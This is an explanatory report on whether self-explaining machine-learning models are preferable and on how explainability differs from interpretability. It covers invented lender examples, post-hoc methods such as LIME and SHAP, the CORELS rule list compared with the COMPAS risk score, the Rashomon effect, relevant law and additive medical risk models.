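# Whether models that explain themselves are always preferable, and why explainable does not mean interpretable

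## What it means for a model to explain itself

A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs into a prediction, using numbers that a training procedure has fitted to past data. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to estimate the risk of disease, and courts in the United States use them to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. People affected by a prediction often want to know the reasons for it. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may want to contest the decision or do better next time. Research on how to explain predictions is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Some XAI researchers design models so that an explanation comes with every prediction. Others train whatever model predicts best and work out an explanation afterwards.

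In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) call inherent explainability, where the explanation is designed into the model, the gold standard of the field. They also criticize the field for having no consistent definition or test of it, and say that researchers rely on either metrics or intuition.

### One refusal, explained twice

An invented applicant earns £30,000 a year, opened a first credit account eight years ago, has missed no payment in the past two years and owes £18,000. Lender A scores applications with a four-row points table and approves anyone who reaches 5 points.

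| Row | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £40,000 or more | +3 | 0 |
| Credit history of five years or more | +2 | +2 |
| No missed payment in two years | +3 | +3 |
| Debt above half of yearly income | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | 3 |

The lender refuses the loan. The table is the whole model, and nothing else affects the decision. A clerk can redo the sum in a few seconds and see that paying off £3,000 of debt would raise the total to 5 and get the loan approved.

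Lender B uses a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic with many fitted numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. The network takes forty inputs and estimates this applicant's chance of repaying at 58%, below the 70% the lender wants. Nobody can read a reason off the network, so the lender runs a separate method on it that lists how the inputs moved the estimate from the average applicant's 74%. Income lowers it by 11 percentage points and debt by 9, the clean payment record raises it by 5 and the long credit history by 3, and the other thirty-six inputs together lower it by 4, which brings it to 58%.

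The two explanations look much alike, since each lists a few familiar items with a number for each. But changing a row of lender A's table would change its decisions, whereas lender B could throw its list away and the network would decide exactly as before.

Each input to a lender's model, such as income, is a *feature*. Lender A's model is *self-explaining*, or inherently explainable, which means that its designers built it to contain or produce an explanation of its output. A model can be self-explaining even if its explanation is poor. Lender B's list is a *post-hoc explanation*, which means that a method outside the model's original design computed it after training. The list is also an *attribution*, a set of numbers for how much each feature or concept contributed to an output. Lender B could instead have fitted a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the network, perhaps a points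 table that agrees with it on nine applications out of ten.

A *black box* is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Lender A's table would be a black box to the public if the lender kept it secret. A *transparent* model is one whose computation can be inspected, whether or not anyone can follow it. Lender B could make its network transparent by publishing every number in it, but the network would still be too complicated to follow. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million fitted numbers and performs about 10 billion operations to label a single picture. People usually want a model to be *interpretable*, which here means that a stated audience can correctly understand how it behaves. The audience has to be stated because a model's engineers may understand it when the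 applicants do not.

### Four properties of an explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for self-explaining models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that inherently interpretable models should replace black boxes wherever a decision can do serious harm, because such models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". One of her examples is a five-row points table for predicting re-arrest, much like lender A's. A learning algorithm picked both its rows and its points.

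For lender A the claim is right. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), a paper on post-hoc explanation, likewise states, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". As a claim about self-explaining models in general, though, it involves four separate properties. It asserts that the model supplies an explanation and that the explanation is faithful, and most readers will also assume that the explanation is informative and that they can understand it. Three more invented lenders show how a model can have some of these properties without the others.

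Lender C trains a network to output a score and a sentence explaining it, using reasons that loan officers wrote down for old decisions. For the applicant above, the network outputs a refusal with the sentence "Refused because of high debt". An employee re-enters the application with different amounts of debt, from zero upwards, and the score never changes, so the explanation is false. An explanation is *faithful* if it is true to what the model actually computes, and *plausible* if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Lender C's sentence is very plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that training on explanations written by people pushes a system towards plausibility but doesn't guarantee faithfulness. They describe a judge who reads a convincing account of a crime-risk prediction and takes it for the model's real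 reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all in that setting, because it can have legal consequences.

Lender D's printout reads "Refused because the estimated chance of repayment is below 70%". This is faithful, since the system does compare the estimate with 70%, but it is useless to anyone who already knows that the lender refused and where the cut-off lies. An explanation is *informative* when it rules out some ways the model might behave that the prediction alone leaves open. This one rules out none, because it fits a network that uses only income, one that uses only the applicant's postcode, and one that does something nobody has thought of.

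Lender E has a points table too, but with two thousand rows, most of them like "V113 above 0.42: +0.37". The table could hardly be more informative, because it settles the outcome for every possible applicant and so excludes every other way the model could behave, but a loan officer would learn nothing from it. An explanation is *comprehensible* when the people it is meant for understand it correctly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make the same point in *Why Should I Trust You?* about models that add up weighted features. When hundreds or thousands of features matter, it is unreasonable to expect users to understand why the model made a prediction, even if they can see every weight. They add that the audience matters, since a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small diagram of probabilistic dependencies, while a layperson would do better with a handful of weighted features.

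An explanation can have one of the four properties without having the ones before it. Lender C's sentence, for example, is easy to understand but false. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case in which a system highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what its prediction rests on. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. A study could correctly find that users do better with these explanations, but that result would not show that the explanations are faithful. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats the understandability and faithfulness of an explanation as independent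 concerns.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a self-explaining model's "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise," and they want its explanations to face the same tests as post-hoc ones. They also think faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation that approximates a model's reasoning loses information, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and a thorough enough search will find a counter-example. Lender A avoids this only because its explanation leaves nothing out. That is possible while a model is small, and much of the argument over self-explaining models is about what happens as they grow larger.

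### A disputed vocabulary

Researchers use the words "interpretable" and "explanation" in incompatible ways. Rudin contrasts the two. An *interpretable* model is one whose form the designer has constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain, for instance that more missed payments should never improve a score. An *explanation*, in the usage Rudin criticises, is a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of what a black box does. Rudin would rather call these models summaries of predictions. By Rudin's definition, a model can count as interpretable because of its form, before anyone has checked whether a person understands it.

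Gilpin and colleagues write, "Explainable models are interpretable by default, but the reverse is not always true." This seems to contradict the idea that a model can be explainable and yet not interpretable, though their definitions reduce the conflict. They judge an explanation by its interpretability, meaning that a person can understand the description, and by its completeness, meaning that the description is accurate enough to anticipate the system's behaviour. Revealing every parameter of a network would be perfectly complete but nearly impossible to interpret. For them, an explainable system needs both qualities, so it is interpretable by definition.

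Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability as an understanding of a model's structure and explainability as the further step of connecting that structure to knowledge of the domain. They conclude that explainable but uninterpretable models in general "do not exist", because the further step requires some understanding of the structure. *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) allows for such models. It counts a model as explainable if someone can give a human-understandable explanation of what it does, even if nobody can trace its exact logic. Jacovi and Goldberg use the two words interchangeably, as do Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently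 Interpretable Machine Learning*, collected conflicting definitions from more than a dozen works. One equates the terms, another makes explainability the stronger of the two, and a third treats explainability as a property of the algorithm and interpretability as something that varies from person to person.

This report uses "interpretability" and "explainability" much as Zhong (2026) does in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations come about. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make something understandable. A model can therefore give an explanation that an observer does not understand.

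On this usage, a model can be explainable without being interpretable, because a self-explaining model only has to come with an account of itself, while an interpretable one has to leave an audience with a correct understanding. Lenders C, D and E all have self-explaining models, but none of those explanations would give the applicant a correct understanding of how the model behaves. Advocates of self-explaining models less often mention that a model can also be interpretable without explaining itself, since the definition doesn't require the understanding to come from the model's own explanation. If lender B's staff studied a few hundred attributions and came away with a correct understanding of how the network behaves, the network would be interpretable to them. Whether post-hoc explanations ever achieve this is an empirical question that a definition shouldn't settle in advance.

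### Three senses of transparency

Zachary Lipton distinguished three senses of "transparent" in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) and questioned the common view that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not.

*Simulatability* is a property of the model as a whole. A model has it if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lender A's clerk does this with a pencil. Researchers have since extended the term to explanations, and test it by giving people an input and its explanation and asking them to predict the output. In this wider sense, simulatability is the degree to which a person can work out a model's output from the model or from its explanation.

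*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Lender A's rows have this property, but Lender E's "V113" does not, because a weight on a feature that nobody can identify means nothing to the reader. Lipton warns against relying on decomposability too readily, even where it seems to hold. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. The weight appears to describe only the effect of vaccination, but it partly reflects which other features the modeller included.

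*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep neural networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote.

No family of models automatically satisfies all three senses. A linear model with enough features, a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree may be harder to simulate than a compact neural network. Merry and colleagues similarly propose a test of explainability that a neural network with few connections might pass and a regression with very many terms might fail. They also distinguish an *explainable* model, which allows an explanation, from an *explained* one, for which somebody has produced and verified an explanation.

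Size can also matter less for one decision than for the model as a whole. Rudin describes a loan model that refuses credit if any one of perhaps hundreds of conditions holds, such as a credit history that is too short plus at least one bad past trade, at least four bad past trades, or a recent delinquency plus a high percentage of delinquent trades. A refused client needs to see only one condition that applies, because that condition is enough for a refusal. The client can quickly check the decision without knowing how the model treats other people. Lipton notes the same thing about decision trees, where the path to any one prediction may be short even though the tree is enormous. So when someone claims that people can follow a model, it helps to ask whether they mean one output or the whole model.

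### Explanations computed afterwards

In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) used a language model to classify some 2,000 papers on the interpretability of language systems. They found that people who do not develop such systems favour two common post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, probably because the software is easy to use.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the black box's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights of this local surrogate are the explanation.

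SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, writes a prediction as a base value, which is the model's average output, plus one number for each feature:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

To find a feature's number, the method reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes when that feature is revealed, and averages this change over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of numbers meets three conditions: the numbers add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same. The proof assumes a rule for what the model outputs when a feature is missing, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of rule matters.

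For a linear model with independent features, the calculation reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the distance from the average. To apply this to lender A, suppose that half of all applicants earn £40,000 or more, 70% have a long credit history, 80% have a clean record and 30% have high debt, and that these features are independent. The average total is then 4.7 points. Income contributes 3 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.5, credit history 2 × (1 − 0.7) = +0.6, the clean record 3 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.6 and debt −2 × (1 − 0.3) = −1.4. Adding these to the average gives the applicant's total of 3. The points table gives this applicant 0 for income, while the attribution is −1.5. Both figures are correct, because points are measured from zero and attributions from the average applicant. Even a faithful attribution of a very simple model can therefore mislead a reader who doesn't know which baseline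 it uses.

Saliency maps are used mainly for images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a version that is specific to one image and one class, such as "dog". The method computes how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the network's score for that class, and displays the result as a picture in which influential regions appear bright.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of telling a rejected loan applicant that the lender would have granted the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The ideal counterfactual changes the input as little as possible, though a decision may have several counterfactuals. Finding them does not require describing the model's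 internal logic.

### Two camps

Madsen and colleagues sort researchers into two camps. The intrinsic camp believes that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. The post-hoc camp believes that black boxes can also be explained, even if doing so may be hard, and that black boxes will be useful for a wider range of tasks than models built under the intrinsic camp's constraints.

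Madsen and colleagues think the disagreement between the post-hoc and intrinsic camps has a more practical basis than the often-cited question of whether explanation reduces accuracy. Companies mostly take general-purpose models off the shelf and think about explanations later, and many lack the expertise to build a custom model. The post-hoc camp accepts this and develops methods for explaining the models people already use. The intrinsic camp replies that convenience doesn't matter if nobody can guarantee a faithful explanation of those models.

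Madsen and colleagues side with neither camp. The alternatives they discuss include models that output a prediction together with an explanation of it, such as a chatbot that gives reasons for its answers. They use "self-explaining" only for this kind of model. This report also applies the term to lender A's points table, because there too the explanation comes from the model itself. Lender A's explanation is the computation, however, while a chatbot's stated reasons, like lender C's sentence, are one more output of a black box, and nothing in the design forces them to match whatever produced the answer. Madsen and colleagues call the chatbot's approach potentially quite dangerous for that reason, and found little evidence as of 2024 that such explanations were faithful.

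The belief about accuracy is the easiest to test of those that divide the camps. Researchers can choose a decision for which a black box is already in use, fit a small self-explaining model to comparable records, and count the errors each model makes.

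## A three-rule list and the COMPAS risk score

The best-known comparison of this kind involves COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime on a scale from 1 to 10. Northpointe, now called equivant, sells it and keeps the formula secret. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), COMPAS had assessed over a million offenders since 1998.

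Its rival fits in four lines. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, an algorithm that learns short lists of if-then rules from data. It produced this list for predicting re-arrest within two years:

| | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| If | age 18–20 and male | re-arrest |
| Else if | age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences | re-arrest |
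| Else if | more than 3 prior offences | re-arrest |
| Else | | no re-arrest |

A reader starts at the top and stops at the first condition that holds. Like lender A's points table, the list is the whole model, so it is faithful and informative.

Its oddities are just as easy to see. The list predicts re-arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with three. For a man with a clean record, the prediction changes from re-arrest to no re-arrest on his twenty-first birthday. A defence lawyer could raise either point within a minute of seeing the list. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, don't recommend using such a list, but they value it because people who can see what it computes can criticise it.

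### How CORELS chooses the rules

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = (share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The researcher sets λ, the penalty for each rule. The final "else" line isn't counted, so the list above has three rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error on the training cases by more than one percentage point. Angelino and colleagues trained on about 6,200 people at a time, so a new rule would have to reduce the number of wrong predictions by more than 62.

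Suppose a three-rule list gets 33.5% of cases wrong and a four-rule list gets 32.8% wrong. At λ = 0.01 they score 0.365 and 0.368, so CORELS keeps the shorter one. At λ = 0.005, the value used for the published accuracy figures, they score 0.350 and 0.348, so it keeps the longer one. The data cannot determine the right λ, because λ expresses how much accuracy someone is willing to give up for a shorter list.

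Finding the best list is hard because there are so many candidates. The researchers had about 122 possible conditions, and they estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. CORELS avoids checking them all by using the fact that a later rule can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes, because the first rule that matches a case decides it. The opening rules' mistakes, plus the penalty for including those rules, are therefore the minimum score for every longer list that begins with them. If that minimum is no lower than the score of the best complete list so far, CORELS discards all those longer lists at once. On the re-arrest data it finished in about a minute, with a proof that no list built from those conditions scores better on the training cases. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of model, so only a direct comparison can show whether they predict better.

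### The comparison in Broward County

The data come from ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 of these cases. They repeatedly trained CORELS on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score (5 or above) as a prediction of re-arrest.

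| | CORELS list | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | age, sex, prior offences | a questionnaire with 137 variables, not all used in the risk scores |
| Mean test accuracy | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Who can see the calculation | anyone | the company and, it says, the agencies that use the tool |

Accuracy varied by almost two percentage points from one tenth of the data to the next, so the half-point gap is too small to be meaningful. Neither result is impressive, because 46% of these people were re-arrested and a model that always predicted "no re-arrest" would be right 54% of the time.

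The rule list isn't obviously fairer either. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who were not re-arrested, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Angelino and colleagues found similar gaps for their lists, which don't use race. They suggest that the gaps arise because black defendants in the data tend to be younger and to have longer criminal records, an explanation anyone can check against the rules.

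COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, and it may not be complicated, so this result isn't clearly a win for simple models over complicated ones. Rudin writes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if Northpointe published it, and Rudin and colleagues report that the company has described it as logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability. Angelino and colleagues provide better evidence about complexity. They ran other models on the same data, including random forests and boosted trees, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and no algorithm had a statistically significant advantage in accuracy. A CORELS list restricted to age and prior offences also did about as well as COMPAS. The Dartmouth researchers confirmed that those two inputs are enough to match COMPAS, and found that untrained people answering an online survey matched it too.

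### Five objections to explained black boxes

Rudin's case against explaining black boxes goes beyond accuracy. Rudin makes five objections:

1. The supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, particularly for tables of meaningful features.
2. A post-hoc explanation is not faithful to what the black box computes. It will be wrong for some inputs, and it may rely on different features.
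3. An explanation can be correct and still leave out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, a saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both show where the network is looking and neither shows what it does with what is there.
4. People struggle to combine a black box's output with facts it doesn't know about. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who can't see how many points age or past crimes contributed has no scale on which to add it.
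5. Complicated models invite human error. Staff make mistakes when they enter the data, and anyone who attaches an explanation to a faulty model then has two models to troubleshoot.

The objections about judges and data entry are as much about secrecy and the number of inputs as about explanation. Neither objection would apply to a published formula with four inputs, and typing errors would still affect a self-explaining model with a hundred inputs.

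### The arithmetic of data entry

Rudin puts the number of COMPAS factors at more than 130 and supposes that staff get 1% of entries wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that a form contains at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

or 73%. For the three inputs of the rule list it is 3%.

The figure of 130 is open to dispute. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs, such as help with employment, and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. With 26 inputs, the chance of an error falls to 23%, still nearly eight times the figure for the rule list. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) also overstates the problem when it suggests that a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every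 form. Even with 130 items, only about 37% of forms would have two or more errors. An error may also leave the score unchanged.

Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole and only afterwards noticed a mistake in his COMPAS form. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. He could see the inputs but not the formula, whereas with the rule list he could have redone the prediction himself. But a simple formula doesn't prevent mistakes by itself. In California, somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system, and the defendant was released before trial and killed a bystander.

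### A surrogate that used race

To find out whether COMPAS treated black and white defendants differently, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression that predicted who got a medium or high score. Its inputs included age, sex, prior offences, later re-arrest and race. The coefficient for being black was 0.477, and ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than otherwise similar white defendants. The published coefficients reproduce that figure. For a white man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offences and no later re-arrest, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For an otherwise identical black man, it gives 25.9%, which is 1.45 times as high.

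The regression is in effect a surrogate for COMPAS, and Rudin uses it as the main example of an unfaithful explanation. A surrogate can approximate a black box's outputs using a feature that is not an input to the black box, as long as that feature is correlated with ones that are. In these data, race is correlated with both age and criminal history. The explanation "This person scored high because they are black" could therefore fit COMPAS's outputs quite well and still be false about how COMPAS works.

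Rudin and colleagues tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. They plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score for each age, which should belong to people with no criminal record and no other risk factors. If the published formula were right, those lowest scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, they fall steeply until about 33 and more gently after that. They subtracted this age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. For boosted trees, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

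ProPublica's published table has three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so Rudin and colleagues are mistaken when they say that its regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. But the regression can still attribute some of the effect of age to race, because it treats everyone in a band alike, and Rudin and colleagues estimate that the raw score drops by about 0.8 between the ages of 25 and 45.

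None of this proves that COMPAS ignores race. The researchers had no data on the questions about work, education or drug use, some of which could be proxies for race, and they say they can't verify their reconstruction. A model that does equally well without race shows only that the outputs aren't enough to tell whether COMPAS uses it. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the regression as a search for a relationship between race and high scores, a weaker claim than that race is an input. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, concludes that the newsroom's statistics were faulty and had not shown COMPAS to be biased. However, the gap between 45% and 23% comes from counting errors and doesn't depend on the regression.

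The same ambiguity appears outside the courts. *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations* (2023) trained random forests on six datasets, then compared rules extracted from each forest with rules learned directly from the data. On a dataset about who earns more than $50,000 a year, the two methods produced very different rules that agreed with the forest about equally often. So a reader can't infer from a high rate of agreement which features the forest used. The directly learned rules also often matched the forest's predictions at least as well as the extracted ones, even though they were learned without access to the forest. In those cases, explaining the forest had no advantage over learning a simple model directly.

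### Whether a post-hoc explanation must be wrong

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so people can't trust it.

This argument holds for a surrogate meant to replace the whole model. A simple surrogate that matched the model's output for every input could be used in its place, and if no such surrogate exists, every simple one gives a wrong output for some input. But many explanations describe much less than the whole model. Suppose lender B, whose neural network refused the loan applicant, says the network would have estimated a 71% chance of repayment, enough for approval, if the applicant had £6,000 less debt and nothing else changed. An employee can check this by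 entering the changed application. If the network returns 71%, the statement is true of the network, even though it leaves out almost everything the network does.

Rudin accepts a partial explanation when a loan model has hundreds of conditions and a refused client is shown only one. Anybody can read that condition off the model, whereas lender B's applicant depends on the lender to run the test honestly.

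Rudin's specific complaints about counterfactuals concern their usefulness. Several changes might each reverse a refusal, and the applicant needs the one that is easiest for them. The lender doesn't know whether that is saving money or getting a better-paid job, and the applicant may discover halfway through that the recommended change is harder than it looked. These are good reasons to doubt that one counterfactual is enough for a serious decision, but they don't make it false. In terms of the four properties, a correct counterfactual is faithful and usually easy to understand, but it isn't very informative, because many different networks would reverse the refusal after the same change.

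### Why a simple model may exist

It might seem lucky that three rules can match a random forest. Rudin's explanation is the *Rashomon effect*, a name the statistician Leo Breiman gave to the existence of many different models that are about equally accurate. It comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is below some threshold. If L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model and ε is the tolerated difference, a common form of the definition is

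Rashomon set = all f with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Data are finite and noisy, so they can't determine a single best model. If the set of good models, called the Rashomon set, is large, it probably includes a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that it does, but only under certain assumptions. As *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) presents the main idea, simple functions are often scattered among complicated ones closely enough that any sizeable region of complicated functions contains a simple one. A large enough Rashomon set contains whole regions of this kind, so it also contains simple models.

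Nobody can list every good model, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests a rough way to tell whether there are many. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, the Rashomon set (the set of good models) is probably large. On the Broward data, they clearly do. Re-arrest is also likely to be a noisy outcome, since it depends on later events that no questionnaire records.

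The argument is weaker where the input nearly determines the answer. A good network can almost always identify whether a clear photograph shows a dog, so a simple model is much less likely to be nearly as good. The argument also doesn't provide a way to find the simple model, which may take a search as laborious as CORELS's. And a mathematically simple function, such as a polynomial of lower degree, can still be meaningless to a judge.

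A large Rashomon set also means that a person's prediction can depend on which model is chosen. In seven of the ten training runs, Angelino and colleagues got a list like the one above except that the second rule covered ages 21 to 22. The list above predicts re-arrest for a 23-year-old with two prior offences, while the other predicts none. Anyone can see how each list reaches its prediction, but that doesn't explain why the court should use one and not the other. Rudin sees this freedom as an advantage because an expert can choose whichever accurate model makes most sense, but the 23-year-old might reasonably want to know who chose the model and why.

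### The evidence on accuracy

For ordinary tables of data, a good deal of evidence supports Rudin. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin reports, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm could. The organisers of FICO's 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead, found no difference in performance, and won a prize. Rudin also suspects that published comparisons exaggerate the benefits of complexity, because journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains, and researchers tune their own methods more carefully than the methods they compare against.

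Larger tests have since reached similar conclusions. In a 2025 paper, Kruschel and colleagues compared additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

In 2025, however, Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat the earlier methods they tested by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Those methods included boosted trees, the usual standard for this kind of data, so a small model that ties with boosted trees may no longer tie with the best model available. This doesn't show that TabPFN would predict re-arrest any better, because there may be nothing left to gain on very noisy data. But parity has to be checked again for each problem and each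 new generation of models.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where the inputs are raw pixels and a short list of rules about individual pixels would make no sense. For images, Rudin instead builds neural networks with an interpretable part, such as one that compares pieces of a photograph with pieces of training images, and claims roughly equal accuracy for them. These networks are interpretable in a much looser sense than a list anyone can work through by hand. The gap between rule lists and neural networks is wider still for open-ended text, where no rule list comes close to writing essays and computer programs as large language models do in 2026.

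### A conditional mandate, and the law

Rudin's proposed rule is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Where no such model exists, the rule allows the black box. Rudin has not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that needs one, but the rule doesn't assume that none exist. The paper also offers a weaker version, which would let organisations use a black box if they reported how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

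The main difficulty with the stronger rule is deciding when its condition holds. Failing to find an equally accurate interpretable model doesn't prove that none exists, and a company that profits from secrecy has little reason to search hard. Rudin would put the burden on the company and treat the sale of an unnecessary black box as something like false advertising. To keep people building interpretable models, a public body could pay a lump sum for one and release it. Rudin concedes that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away from areas where machine learning would help. On the Broward evidence, the rule would keep COMPAS out of use as long as it stayed secret. If COMPAS is a short weighted sum, Northpointe might be able to comply by publishing it.

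The main laws in force in late 2026 require explanations, and sometimes openness, but don't require anyone to replace a black box with an equally accurate interpretable model. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. Angelino and colleagues took the regulation to require interpretable predictions. Rudin, one of those colleagues, later read it as requiring only an explanation, and thought it unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate.

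The EU's Court of Justice answered part of that question in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. In effect, the explanation has to be both faithful and comprehensible. A good post-hoc explanation might meet that standard, but Lender E's two thousand rows probably would not, even though they are the complete model.

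The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 with duties that phase in over several years, gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever kind of model they use. A 2019 Idaho law opens pretrial risk tools to public inspection and lets defendants review how their own scores were calculated. A vendor there can't keep a pretrial formula secret the way Northpointe did with COMPAS, but it could still comply by publishing a neural network that nobody can follow.

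## Medical risk formulas, from pneumonia curves to ten thousand coefficients

The rule list for re-arrest uses only three features. A doctor treating pneumonia has dozens of measurements to weigh, and for some of them a single cut-off isn't enough. Body temperature, for example, is a bad sign when very low and a worse one when very high. Additive models handle such data by giving each feature its own curve and adding up the results.

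A *generalised additive model*, or GAM, has the form

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

where p is the predicted probability of an event, such as death, and x₁ to xₘ are the features. The training procedure fits the constant β₀ and the curves f₁ to fₘ. Each curve converts the value of one feature into points, which may be positive or negative. The function g puts the probability on a scale that suits addition, usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Lender A's points table works in much the same way, with a single step in place of each curve.

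### Asthma and the risk of death

In the mid-1990s a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided they were too risky to use on patients. They were worried because a less accurate program, which learned rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

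*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains that the rule was true of the data because asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A model trained on these records therefore estimates the risk of death for patients who get the usual care. But hospitals would have used the estimate to decide who gets that care, and an asthmatic patient sent home because of a low score would lose the treatment that made the score low. Testing the model on other patients from the same records wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the asthmatic patients among them had also gone to intensive care, so their low scores were correct.

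The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have dealt with it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they were more concerned about patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and a network might then treat pregnancy as lowering risk without anyone noticing. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that the researchers could change.

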